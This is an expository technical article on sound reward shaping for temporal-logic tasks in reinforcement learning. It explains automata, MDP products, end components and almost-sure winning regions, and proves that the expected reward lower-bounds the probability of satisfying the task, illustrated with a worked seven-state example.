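# Sound Reward Shaping from Almost-Sure Winning Regions: Certified Lower Bounds on Temporal-Logic Satisfaction in Reinforcement Learning

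## Background: rewards, temporal-logic tasks and what a sound reward promises

Sound reward shaping is a technique for agents whose tasks are written as formulas in temporal logic, a language for describing what should happen over time. Before the agent acts, an offline computation finds situations from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability one. The agent earns reward for reaching those situations, and its expected reward is then a lower bound on the probability that it satisfies the formula. The name comes from *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (May 2026) by Zhou, Gao and Yu, a paper about agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. The idea is simplest when the agent can see the full state, and it draws on reinforcement learning and the verification of probabilistic systems.

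### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn how to act by trial and error. It usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state s₀ and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′). P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For a robot in a warehouse, the state might include its position and battery charge, "drive north" would be an action, and P would account for the chance that the wheels slip. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend only on the current state or on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose at random. Together, an MDP and a policy define a probability distribution over infinite runs s₀a₀s₁a₁….

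The agent usually does not know P. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the common setup, in which the agent has a simulator or the real machine. The agent can reset it to the starting state or advance it one step with a chosen action. The agent sees the next state but not the probability of reaching it.

A reward is a number for each transition, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can. Since runs never end, the usual objective is the expected value of the discounted return,

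r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps counts for about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum finite, and it also has a technical use. Q-learning, a classical algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated return for every state and action. Its convergence proof relies on the discount to shrink the error with each round of updates, as Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, point out.

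Rewards are hard to choose because what people want from an agent is often qualitative. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, warns that carelessly translating such goals into numbers can produce unwanted policies. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, recall a well-known case from 1998. Two researchers gave an agent learning to ride a bicycle an extra reward that seemed sensible, and the agent began riding in circles.

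### Tasks as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets a person state the task itself and leave the numbers for later. Computer scientists first used it in the 1970s to specify what a correct system should do. Its smallest pieces are propositions that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the charger". Formulas combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators about time. The basic operators are "next" (○) and "until" (U), and two more follow from "until". "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for "true until φ". "Always φ", written □φ, says that φ never fails, which is ¬◇¬φ. Four short formulas cover much of what people ask of an agent:

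| Task | Formula | Meaning | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | ◇a | a holds at some moment | Yes | No |
| Avoid | □¬h | h never holds | No | Yes |
| Recur | □◇g | g holds again and again, without end | No | No |
| Settle | ◇□c | from some moment on, c holds forever | No | No |

The order of the operators matters. □◇g means that after every moment there is a later one at which g holds, so the agent may leave g any number of times if it always returns. ◇□c means that c eventually holds forever, though it may fail finitely many times first. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that standard control problems fit these patterns. Balancing a pole on a cart is □up, driving an underpowered car up a hill is ◇goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is ◇□up.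 Formulas can also be combined, so a robot that must keep returning to its charger and never enter a hazard has the task □◇charger ∧ □¬hazard.

A single run either satisfies a formula or violates it. In a stochastic environment, a policy π can produce many different runs, so it has a satisfaction probability, Pr^π(φ), which is the probability that a run of π satisfies the formula φ. This equals the expected reward if every run that satisfies φ receives 1 and every other run receives 0. That reward would be ideal, except that for most formulas it could be given only at the end of a run, and the runs are infinite.

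### Why an ordinary reward fits badly

In a reach task, the reward can come as soon as a run visits a, since the run has then succeeded whatever happens next. An avoid task allows a penalty at the moment of failure. Recur and settle tasks allow neither. A robot may lose the ability to return to its charger after ten thousand visits, or may go on to visit it infinitely often after never having been there. Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if some fixed number of steps always decides it, as with "a holds now and at the next step". None of the four formulas in the table is finitary. Even ◇a is not, because a run that has not reached a after a million steps may reach it later.

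An obvious remedy for a recur task is to give a reward of 1 for each visit to g. Discounting then distorts the comparison between policies. Take γ = 0.99 and suppose that one policy visits g at each of the first hundred steps, then falls into a pit and stays there. Its return is about 63. A steadier policy that visits g at every tenth step forever has a return of about 10.5. The first policy has the higher return, although it satisfies □◇g with probability zero and the second satisfies it with probability one. At γ = 0.999 the steady policy has the higher return, roughly 100 to 95, but a policy that visits g at each of the first thousand steps before falling into the pit has a return of over 600.

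The same bias affects reach tasks even with the simplest reward. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) that if the agent receives 1 on first reaching the target, a run that gets there at step k earns γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a safe route of fifty steps has an expected return of about 0.61, while a one-step gamble that succeeds with probability 0.7 has an expected return of about 0.69.

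Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward can avoid this problem if its designer does not know the transition probabilities. Their counterexample has four states. From the start, action a₁ leads to the target and action a₂ leads to a waiting state. Suppose at first that the agent can never leave the waiting state. Any reward that works must then give a₁ a higher discounted return than a₂, by some margin. Now let a₁ fail with a small probability, and let the agent move from the waiting state to the target with a tiny probability at each step. Action a₂ is now certain to reach the target eventually and a₁ is not, so a₂ is the right choice. But a discounted return depends almost entirely on some number of early steps, and if the two probabilities are small enough, what happens in those steps barely changes. Action a₁ therefore still has the higher return. The argument also covers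 rewards that depend on the whole history.

Averaging the reward over time instead of discounting it solves part of the problem. Alur and colleagues show that long-run average rewards can express reach and avoid tasks exactly; for a reach task, the reward is 1 at every step after the target is reached. But they prove that no single finite-memory reward of this kind works for □◇b in every MDP. A policy can visit b infinitely often but so rarely that the visits barely affect the average. Such a reward may therefore rank a policy that visits b often but sometimes fails above one that visits b rarely but never fails.

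### Three promises

Work on rewards for temporal-logic tasks makes promises of three kinds, and it is easy to take one for another.

One promise is that the reward preserves optimality, meaning that every policy that maximises the expected return also maximises the satisfaction probability. This property doesn't depend on how an agent is trained. The impossibility results above concern this promise. Several methods get around them with adjustable parameters, such as a discount factor close enough to one. Chang and Bansal object that these translations are faithful only past a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so nobody can certify a particular setting in advance. Even when a reward preserves optimality, the best policy may have a satisfaction probability of only 0.3 in an unfavourable environment. The promise also doesn't cover policies that are only nearly optimal,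 which are what training usually produces. For reach and avoid tasks, Alur and colleagues show that no translation into discounted rewards guarantees that a nearly optimal return implies a nearly optimal satisfaction probability, even if the translation may modify the MDP.

A separate promise is that learning converges, so that the policies an algorithm produces approach the best satisfaction probability. The weaker version speaks of the limit of endless training. The stronger version, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, asks for a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that one can state beforehand. Yang and colleagues proved that PAC learning is possible for finitary formulas and for no others. Their intuition needs only two small worlds. In both, the agent sits in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p per attempt,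 the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The worlds differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions it can only guess. To keep the risk of a bad policy below δ it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05 that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. An agent that does not know p cannot tell which number applies.

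This result does not rule out convergence in the limit, on which there has been quick progress in 2026. Palasamudram and colleagues run learning in stages. At stage k the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, and it halves its error tolerance and allowed chance of failure with each stage. The chances of failure have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy it returns is exactly optimal. Chang and Bansal use no model of the world. They run Q-learning without a discount and prove that it converges for reach tasks, provided the run must eventually end in success or failure, whatever the agent does. (A standard construction converts other MDPs to this form.) Their proof relies on the expected time until the run ends, where the classical proof relies on the discount. An engineer who stops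 training on a given day cannot learn from either result how good the current policy is. In the staged method, the stage after which all policies are optimal depends on features of the MDP that the learner does not know.

That engineer needs a promise that the one policy the agent will actually run satisfies the formula with probability at least p. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) treats checking a given policy as a separate problem from learning a good one. Trial runs alone are not enough for this check. In a reach task, each success is final, so a large batch of successes supports a statistical lower bound, but it cannot show that the policy succeeds with probability one, since the next run might wander forever. In a recur task, no trial run ever counts as a success. The check therefore needs some knowledge of how the world works. *Probabilistically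 Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires the designer to know only which transitions are sufficiently likely. For a formula with a time limit, its method computes a lower bound, for each state, on the probability of satisfying the formula in the time that remains. During learning, it restricts the agent to actions that keep this probability above a chosen threshold.

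A policy can have a proven lower bound on its probability of satisfying the formula without being optimal. If the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.95 and another is proven to satisfy it with probability at least 0.8, the proof is valid even though 0.8 is below the optimum. A policy can also be optimal without anyone being able to say how likely it is to satisfy the formula.

### What makes a reward sound

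A sound reward aims at the promise about the particular policy. A reward R is sound if its expected total under a policy never exceeds the satisfaction probability that the policy, with its verified continuation, achieves:

E^π[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + R(s₂) + …] ≤ Pr^π̂(φ).

Here π̂ is the policy that follows π until the agent collects its reward, then switches to a continuation already verified offline. The switch is essential because the reward provides no incentive for good behavior after it is collected, and π alone might lead straight from the rewarded state into the hazard.

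The inequality allows a sound reward to undervalue a policy but not to overvalue it. A reward of zero everywhere is sound but useless, so the usefulness of a sound reward depends on how much satisfaction probability it fails to count. Discounting a non-negative reward can only lower its total, so the bound remains valid but becomes weaker. Discounting can still make the agent prefer a worse policy, however. The inequality applies to the true expected total, so when a learner estimates that total from samples, the sampling error must be accounted for separately.

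As in most work in this area, a translator first turns the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run and tracks progress on the formula. Combining the automaton with the MDP gives the product, whose states record both the MDP's state and the progress so far. Other methods would assign rewards at this point, but this procedure first runs an offline algorithm that searches the product for the almost-sure winning region, the set of states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, and stores such a policy. The reward is 1 when the agent first enters the region and 0 otherwise. A learner or planner looks for a policy to maximize the probability of collecting this reward. When the agent enters the region, the stored policy takes over, and the expected reward is the lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

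Giving no reward for states from which success is merely likely loses nothing when the agent has full observation and a correct model. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a classical result that the best satisfaction probability in an MDP equals the best probability of reaching the almost-sure winning region. A state with a 90 per cent chance of success is therefore one from which the agent can reach the region with probability 0.9, and the expected reward already includes that chance. In this setting, the policy that maximises the undiscounted reward, together with its continuation, is also optimal for the formula. The equality does not hold in general when states are hidden, so the bound can then fall short of the best achievable probability.

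The use of winning regions to shape rewards goes back at least to Jiang and colleagues in 2020. In tasks where the objective was a long-run average reward, they computed such a region for avoid-type formulas and gave the agent extra reward for staying inside it. The formulas served as advice, such as that a cleaning robot should always keep the human in view because rubbish tends to appear where people are. The agent's objective remained the original reward, and their theorem guarantees that the best policy for that reward can still be recovered even if it violates the formula. Zhou and colleagues instead made the formula the objective and used the region to derive a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it.

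## Computing the almost-sure winning region offline

When the MDP is finite and the agent can see its state, a graph search on the product finds the almost-sure winning region. The search depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

### The automaton

At each step of a run, a Büchi automaton reads a label, which is the set of propositions that hold in the current state of the world, and moves to its next state. Some automaton states are accepting. The automaton accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often, which is the Büchi condition.

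A three-state automaton is enough for the task □◇g ∧ □¬h. It moves to q₁ when it reads g without h, and to q₀ when it reads neither. When it reads h, it moves to a trap state, q₂, and stays there. Only q₁ is accepting, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs in which g occurs infinitely often and h never occurs.

This automaton is deterministic, since each label leads to one next state. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton, and the standard example is the settle task ◇□c. If this task had one, the automaton would accept every run in which c holds forever from some point on. After any finite sequence of labels, enough consecutive labels with c would therefore bring it to an accepting state. We could then build a run by alternating such stretches with single labels without c. The automaton would accept this run because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but the run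 violates ◇□c because c fails infinitely often.

The remedy is to let the automaton for ◇□c guess when c begins to hold forever. It starts in a state q₀, where it can stay whatever it reads. At any moment it may make the guess by jumping to an accepting state q₁ without reading anything. It stays in q₁ as long as it reads c and falls into a trap when c fails. If c eventually holds forever, a sufficiently late jump leads to acceptance. If c keeps failing, every jump ends in the trap, and a run without a jump never visits an accepting state.

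The states of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) fall into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part contains all accepting states, and the automaton never leaves it after entering. Within that part, each label leads to exactly one next state. A deterministic Büchi automaton, such as the one for □◇g ∧ □¬h, needs no initial part.

*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) shows how to translate any LTL formula directly into an LDBA. In the initial part, the automaton's state records what the rest of the run must satisfy. For the formula x ∨ ○□(y ∨ ◇z), nothing remains to satisfy if the first label contains x, and otherwise □(y ∨ ◇z) remains. When the automaton jumps to the accepting part, it guesses which "always" subformulas hold from that moment on, and the accepting part checks the guess.

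To check □(y ∨ ◇z), the automaton must verify y ∨ ◇z at every step, and new obligations to reach z can arise while earlier ones are still unmet. The automaton tracks one batch of obligations at a time and holds new ones for the next batch. When the current batch is met, it records an acceptance and moves on to the next. If it records infinitely many acceptances, the run has met every obligation. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and Sickert and colleagues give formulas for which no smaller LDBA exists.

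### The product

Each product state is a pair (s, q) of a world state and an automaton state. Taking action a in (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the state the automaton enters from q on reading the label of s′. A product state is accepting if its automaton state is, and B denotes the set of accepting product states. The task is now the Büchi objective □◇B, whatever the original formula was. With N world states and m automaton states, the product has at most N·m states.

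Jumps need a separate rule. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, follow the usual practice of treating each jump as an extra action that changes q with probability one and leaves s unchanged. The agent therefore makes the guess and can choose when to make it. Suppose that c fails in the corridor where the agent starts, that each step takes the agent with probability ½ into a room where c always holds, and that it can stay in that room forever. If it jumps in the corridor, it falls into the trap with probability ½. If it waits until it is in the room, it satisfies ◇□c with probability one.

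Waiting does not help with every automaton. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2019) gives an example that accepts every infinite sequence of a's and b's but has to predict each letter before reading it. If a fair coin produces the letters, every run satisfies the specification, but the probability that every prediction is correct is zero, so the probability of satisfying the Büchi objective in the product is also zero. Limit-determinism alone does not prevent a loss of probability, since an LDBA could require a single guess about the next toss and lose half the probability.

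Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of the Büchi objective in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the specification. The usual translations from LTL to LDBAs, including the one by Sickert and colleagues, have this property. Every accepting run of the product satisfies the formula, so an automaton without this property can make the product's probability too low but never too high, and a lower bound on that probability remains valid for the specification.

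The following MDP, with the task □◇g ∧ □¬h, is small enough to work through by hand:

| State | Label | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | none | a | s5 (0.8) or h (0.2) |
| s0 | none | b | s2 |
| s2 | g | only one | s3 |
| s3 | none | only one | s3 |
| s5 | none | only one | s5 (0.5) or s1 (0.5) |
| s1 | none | c | s4 |
| s1 | none | d | s4 (0.9) or h (0.1) |
| s4 | g | c | s1 |
| h | h | only one | h |

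The agent starts in s0. Action b takes it to s2, where g holds once, and then to the dead end s3. Action a leads randomly to either s5 or the hazard h. From s5 the agent eventually moves to s1, and from there action c takes it back and forth between s1 and s4. The product also has seven reachable states, because each world state always occurs with the same automaton state. This is q₁ for s2 and s4, q₂ for h, and q₀ for the others. The product states can therefore be named after their world states, and B is {s2, s4}.

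### End components

To satisfy a Büchi objective with certainty, the agent needs a part of the product in which it can stay forever and keep returning to an accepting state. An end component is such a place, apart from the accepting state. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, define it as a non-empty set T of states, with a non-empty set of permitted actions for each of them, that meets two conditions:

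- **Closure:** every possible next state of a permitted action is again in T.
- **Connection:** the permitted actions provide a path from every state in T to every other.

In the example, {s1, s4} with action c is an end component. Adding d would break closure because d can lead to h. The single states s3 and h are also end components because each has an action that leads only back to itself. State s5 is not an end component because its only action may lead to s1.

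End components matter because of two facts about finite MDPs. The first is that an agent inside an end component can, with probability one, stay there and visit all of its states infinitely often by choosing among the permitted actions at random. Closure keeps the agent inside. Because the component is connected, a path of fewer than |T| steps leads from any state to any chosen target, and the agent follows this path with probability at least some ε > 0. Each time it misses the target, it has another chance of at least ε, so the probability of missing k times in a row is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero.

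The other fact is that, under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability one. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states this as a lemma on almost-sure absorption. If the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, then with probability one each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, so the set is closed. The run also returns to each of these states after visiting any other, so there are paths between them and the set is connected.

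An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. There can be exponentially many end components, but the algorithm only needs to check the maximal ones, because enlarging a component never removes an accepting state. If two end components overlap, their union is also an end component, as *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) notes, so each state belongs to at most one maximal end component.

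### Why Büchi and not Rabin acceptance

The main alternative to an LDBA is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which needs no guesses and can also express every LTL formula. Its acceptance condition consists of pairs of sets (Bad, Good), and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Bad only finitely often and Good infinitely often.

A maximal end component may fail a Rabin pair's condition because it contains a bad state that a smaller component inside it avoids. For each pair, the algorithm must therefore delete the bad states and decompose what remains into maximal end components. This takes extra work, but verification tools have long done it.

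The problem is worse for anyone deriving rewards from the automaton. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) illustrates this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. One neighbouring cell is labelled g₀, the other is labelled g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The agent can rest or move to one of the two adjacent cells, chosen at random. Its task is to settle permanently in either g₀ or g₁ without entering the forbidden corner. Moving once and then resting succeeds with probability one.

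The Rabin automaton for this task has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁. If the reward is based on a single pair, the agent receives it for only one of the two outcomes, so an agent that lands in the other cell has a reason to move again and risk entering the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, the best policy for either pair succeeds with probability only ⅔. With an LDBA, the agent chooses between g₀ and g₁ by a jump, which it can make after seeing where it has landed.

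LDBAs can also be much smaller than Rabin automata. Sickert and colleagues describe a class of formulas for which the translation to an LDBA increases size exponentially, while the translation to a Rabin automaton increases it doubly exponentially. In *MoChiBA*, Sickert and Křetínský added LDBAs to PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic models, with only minimal changes to its existing algorithms.

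### The algorithm

Given the product, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Find the maximal end components. Compute the strongly connected components of the graph, that is, the largest sets of states with paths both ways between any two members. In each of them, delete every action that may lead outside, then every state left without actions, and every action that may lead to a deleted state. If nothing had to go, the set is a maximal end component. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on what remains.
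2. Keep the maximal end components that contain an accepting state. Let U be the set of all their states.
3. Add the states from which the agent can reach U with probability one. Begin with Y as the set of all product states. Remove from Y every state with no path to U inside Y. Delete every action that may lead out of Y, and remove every state that has lost all its actions. Repeat until nothing changes. The final Y is the almost-sure winning region W.

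Step 1 finds six strongly connected components in the example: {s1, s4} and each of the other five states on its own. The algorithm removes s0, s2 and s5 because both actions at s0 and the only action at s2 lead to other states, and the only action at s5 may do so. It also deletes action d from {s1, s4} because d may lead to h, but s1 and s4 remain connected through c. The maximal end components are {s1, s4}, {s3} and {h}.

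In step 2, only {s1, s4} qualifies, because it contains the accepting state s4. State s2 is also accepting, but no run can visit it more than once, so it belongs to no end component. Hence U = {s1, s4}.

Step 3 starts with all seven states. The algorithm removes s2, s3 and h because they have no path to U. Action a at s0 can now leave Y, because it leads to h with probability 0.2, and action b certainly leaves Y. State s0 has no action left, so the algorithm removes it too. The only action at s5 leads to s5 or s1, both still in Y, so s5 stays. Another pass changes nothing, so W = {s5, s1, s4}.

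State s5 is in the region although it lies in no end component. The probability that the agent is still there after k steps is 0.5ᵏ, so it eventually moves to s1 with probability one. State s0 is outside the region, even though the agent has a good chance of success from it.

Every state the algorithm retains is winning. From each state in W there is a path to U along actions that cannot leave W, so the argument about repeated chances applies again, and the agent reaches U with probability one. The algorithm also discards no winning state. A winning run must end in an accepting end component, and hence in U, so the agent can reach U with probability one from any winning state. It cannot do so from a state with no path to U, or from one where every action risks a move to a state already ruled out.

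The search also yields a winning policy. Inside an accepting component, the agent can choose uniformly at random among the permitted actions, and it then visits every state of the component infinitely often, including an accepting one. To avoid randomness, it can instead take the first action on a shortest path to an accepting state, and any permitted action once there. In the rest of W, the agent takes the first action on a shortest path to U, using only the actions that survived step 3. In the example, the agent waits at s5 and then always plays c. The policy depends only on the current product state, so to follow it in the original MDP, the agent must run the automaton alongside.

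A second algorithm finds the same region without computing end components. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) describes this classical method as two nested loops over a candidate set Y, which initially contains every state. The inner loop collects the states from which the agent can reach an accepting state, and take a further step from there, without risking a move out of Y. The outer loop replaces Y with the result until it stops shrinking. In the seven-state example, the first round removes s3 and h because they cannot reach an accepting state. The second round removes s2, because its only action now leaves Y, and s0, because action a risks h and action b leads only to s2. The third round confirms {s5, s1, s4}.

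### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

Both algorithms use P only to check whether a transition has a probability above zero. This is enough because van der Vegt and colleagues rely on a textbook characterisation that depends only on which transitions are possible. A policy that depends only on the current product state satisfies □◇B with probability one exactly when, from every state it can reach, it can still reach an accepting state.

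If the chance of leaving s5 in the example were one in a million instead of 0.5, the agent would usually wait much longer, but it would still leave with probability one, so W would stay the same. If the chance that d leads to h fell from 0.1 to one in a million, the algorithm would still delete d from the component, because an agent that played d infinitely often would enter the hazard with probability one. Changing the 0.8 at s0 to 0.01 would not affect W either, though it would make the agent much less likely to reach W.

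The argument depends on the set of states being finite. This guarantees a smallest positive transition probability, so each new attempt has a fixed minimum chance of success. With infinitely many states, the exact probabilities can matter. A walker on the integers who steps left or right with equal probability returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. If each step goes right with probability 0.51, the same transitions are possible, but the walker returns only finitely often with probability one.

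Because the region does not depend on the exact transition probabilities, a designer can compute it when they are unknown or only roughly known. But the list of possible transitions has to be right, because a single missing one can make the region wrong.

### The best satisfaction probability is the best probability of reaching the region

From s0 the agent cannot win with certainty. Action a takes it to W with probability 0.8, and the stored policy then succeeds with probability one. Action b never leads to W, and it fails for certain. The best probability of reaching W from s0 is therefore 0.8, and the best satisfaction probability is also 0.8. By the classical result that Palasamudram and colleagues cite, the two numbers agree in every finite, fully observed MDP. For any starting state x of the product,

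max_π Pr_x^π(□◇B) = max_π Pr_x^π(◇W),

where ◇W means that the run enters W at some moment. If the automaton is good for MDPs and x is the starting state that belongs to s₀, the left side is also the best probability of satisfying the original formula.

The proof has one part for each direction. To show that the left side is at least as large as the right, let π be any policy, and let π′ follow π until the agent first enters W, then switch to the stored winning policy. The switch doesn't change the probability of entering W, and once in W the agent satisfies the objective with probability one. Therefore π′ satisfies the objective with probability at least Pr_x^π(◇W).

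For the other direction, again let π be any policy. With probability one, the states that a run of π visits infinitely often form an end component. If the run satisfies □◇B, it visits accepting states infinitely often, and since there are finitely many of them, at least one belongs to this end component. The component is therefore accepting and lies inside a maximal accepting end component, which is part of W, so the run enters W. Hence Pr_x^π(□◇B) ≤ Pr_x^π(◇W).

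Only one of the two directions requires the algorithm to have found the whole region. If a designer runs out of time and keeps only a subset V of W, along with the winning policy, an agent that reaches V and switches to that policy still succeeds with probability one. The best probability of reaching V is therefore still a valid lower bound on the best satisfaction probability. It may no longer be an upper bound, because runs can now succeed without entering V. In the example, keeping only {s1, s4} leaves the bound at 0.8, because every run that enters s5 moves on to s1 with probability one. Keeping no states would lower the bound to zero.

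If the transition probabilities are known exactly, the right side is a reachability problem that linear programming can solve without any learning. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) describes this as the usual method for MDPs. When the probabilities are unknown, the agent still has to learn how to reach W.

### What the computation costs

Computing the region can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. No algorithm avoids this in the worst case, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. Short formulas usually give small automata, however, as the three states for □◇g ∧ □¬h suggest, and the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the product of the model and the automaton.

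Finding the end components is the slowest part of the search. Let n be the number of product states and m the number of transitions. Each round of step 1 takes time proportional to m, and there may be up to n rounds, so the total time is at most proportional to n·m. Later algorithms reduced this to m·n^(2/3), where n^(2/3) is 10,000 for a million states. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) gives a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is proportional to m, up to logarithmic factors. Once the end components are known, finding all states that can reach U with probability one takes time proportional to m, according to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018).

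These bounds assume that the program can list the states one by one. For large models, verification tools often use a symbolic representation, where a compact diagram represents a set of states and each operation acts on whole sets. The classical symbolic method needs about n² such operations. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, 2021) lowers this to about n^(2−ε), for any ε up to ½, but the method must store about n^ε sets at once.

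Bansal and Singh report that, in an earlier comparison, the basic method of step 1 ran faster than symbolic algorithms with better worst-case bounds. Their algorithm keeps the basic method's worst-case bound but avoids some repeated work. It picks a state v and computes the set F of all states reachable from v. An action that may lead from outside F into F cannot belong to any end component, because no path leads back out of F. The new algorithm deletes such an action at once, while the basic method deletes it only after finding all the strongly connected components. On 368 standard benchmarks with a limit of 240 seconds each, the new algorithm solved 19 more than the basic method. On the 149 that both solved, it was 3.81 times as fast on average.

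### Computing the region piece by piece

Sometimes the product is too large to build, even though it consists of many small parts. In a building with many rooms, for example, the agent enters a room by one of a few doors and leaves by another. Van der Vegt and colleagues study MDPs made of components with entrances and exits. A designer can connect components in sequence, place them side by side or loop an exit back to an entrance. They ask what a verifier needs to know about each component to compute the winning region of the whole MDP.

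A component's own winning region is not enough, because a policy may do nothing useful in one room except lead to the next. Van der Vegt and colleagues therefore consider no-lose strategies, under which the agent can always reach either an exit or an accepting state. For each entrance, they record the possible effects of these strategies, where an effect consists of the set of exits the agent may reach and whether it may visit an accepting state on the way. They prove that this information, which is finite because it contains no probabilities, is both necessary and sufficient.

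The seven-state example can be cut into four components, with entrances at s0, s5, s2 and h. At s0, action a has the effect "exits to s5 and h, no accepting state", and action b has "exit to s2, no accepting state". At s5, the agent can play c forever, with the effect "no exit, accepting state". It can also use d, which adds an exit to h. Neither h nor s2 has a no-lose strategy, since the agent ends up somewhere with no exit and no accepting state.

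One way to combine this information is to compute all effects of every component, then of every pair of connected components, and so on. Identical components need only one analysis. The number of effects can grow exponentially with the number of exits, but it stays bounded by a constant if each component has at most a fixed number of exits. A similar method can compute the probabilities of reaching the exits, but this is harder and can take more than polynomial time even with a fixed number of exits.

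Their second algorithm always takes polynomial time. Any two no-lose strategies from the same entrance can be merged into one that chooses at random between their actions. The merged strategy may reach any exit that either of them may reach, so each entrance has a single largest effect, and the algorithm can ignore the others. It begins by allowing all entrances, computes the largest effect at each, and removes the entrances from which the agent can no longer reach an accepting state. Then it recomputes the largest effects using only exits that lead to the remaining entrances. In the example, it removes h and s2 first. Actions a and b at s0 now each have a forbidden exit, so the algorithm removes s0 in the next round. At s5 the agent gives up d and keeps c, and s5 is the only winning entrance.

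The inner step, finding the largest effect at an entrance, is an almost-sure Büchi problem on one component, with the allowed exits counted as accepting states. Existing programs can solve it, and later rounds can often reuse the results. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove the method correct and bound its running time, but do not measure how much time it saves in practice. The method also requires the designer to divide the model into components, and components with few exits benefit most.

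## Turning the region into a reward, and proving the lower bound

Let x₀x₁x₂… be the agent's run through the product, and let T be the first step t at which x_t is in the almost-sure winning region W, with T = ∞ if the run never reaches W. The agent receives a reward of 1 at step T and 0 at every other step, and the training episode ends at T. A run that starts in W receives its reward at step 0.

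The total reward for each run is therefore either 1 or 0, and its expected value under a policy π is Pr^π(T < ∞), the probability that the agent ever enters W. To compute this reward, the training program must run the automaton alongside the simulator, because the same world state can be winning with one automaton state and losing with another. For example, suppose a robot's task is □◇charger ∧ □¬hazard, and it drives through a hazard before reaching a charger where it could stay safely forever. The automaton is already in its trap state, so the robot receives no reward.

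### The proof

Let σ be the winning policy that the offline search stored, and let π̂ follow π before step T and σ from step T on. The previous section used this switch to compare the best probabilities of winning and of reaching W. The same argument gives a lower bound for each particular policy:

Pr^π̂(φ) ≥ Pr^π̂(□◇B) ≥ Σₜ Σ_{x∈W} Pr^π(T = t, xₜ = x) · 1 = Pr^π(T < ∞).

The first inequality holds because every run that satisfies □◇B in the product also satisfies φ. The second holds because σ wins with probability one from every x in W, and the Büchi objective does not depend on what happened before step T.

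The argument requires almost no assumptions about π. The policy can be a table or a neural network, it can be randomized or depend on the whole history, and it can be poorly trained. The argument also holds without knowledge of the transition probabilities, as long as W and σ are correct.

### Why the switch and the single payment matter

Suppose training in the seven-state example produces a policy π that plays a at s0 and the risky action d at s1. Its expected reward is 0.8, the maximum for any policy. But an agent that keeps playing d ends in the hazard with probability one, so π on its own satisfies the formula with probability zero. More training would not correct this, because every episode ends on entry to the region and training never reveals what d does. If the stored policy takes over on entry and plays c, the agent satisfies the formula with probability 0.8.

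Forbidding the agent to leave W would not replace the switch. If s1 had an extra action that did nothing, the agent could wait there forever, inside the region, and never visit an accepting state again.

The agent must also receive the reward only once. If it received 1 for every step in W, the policy that plays d would spend an average of 21 steps there after entering (two at s5, ten at s1 and nine at s4). Its expected total would be 0.8 × 21 = 16.8, which exceeds 1 and so cannot be a lower bound on a probability.

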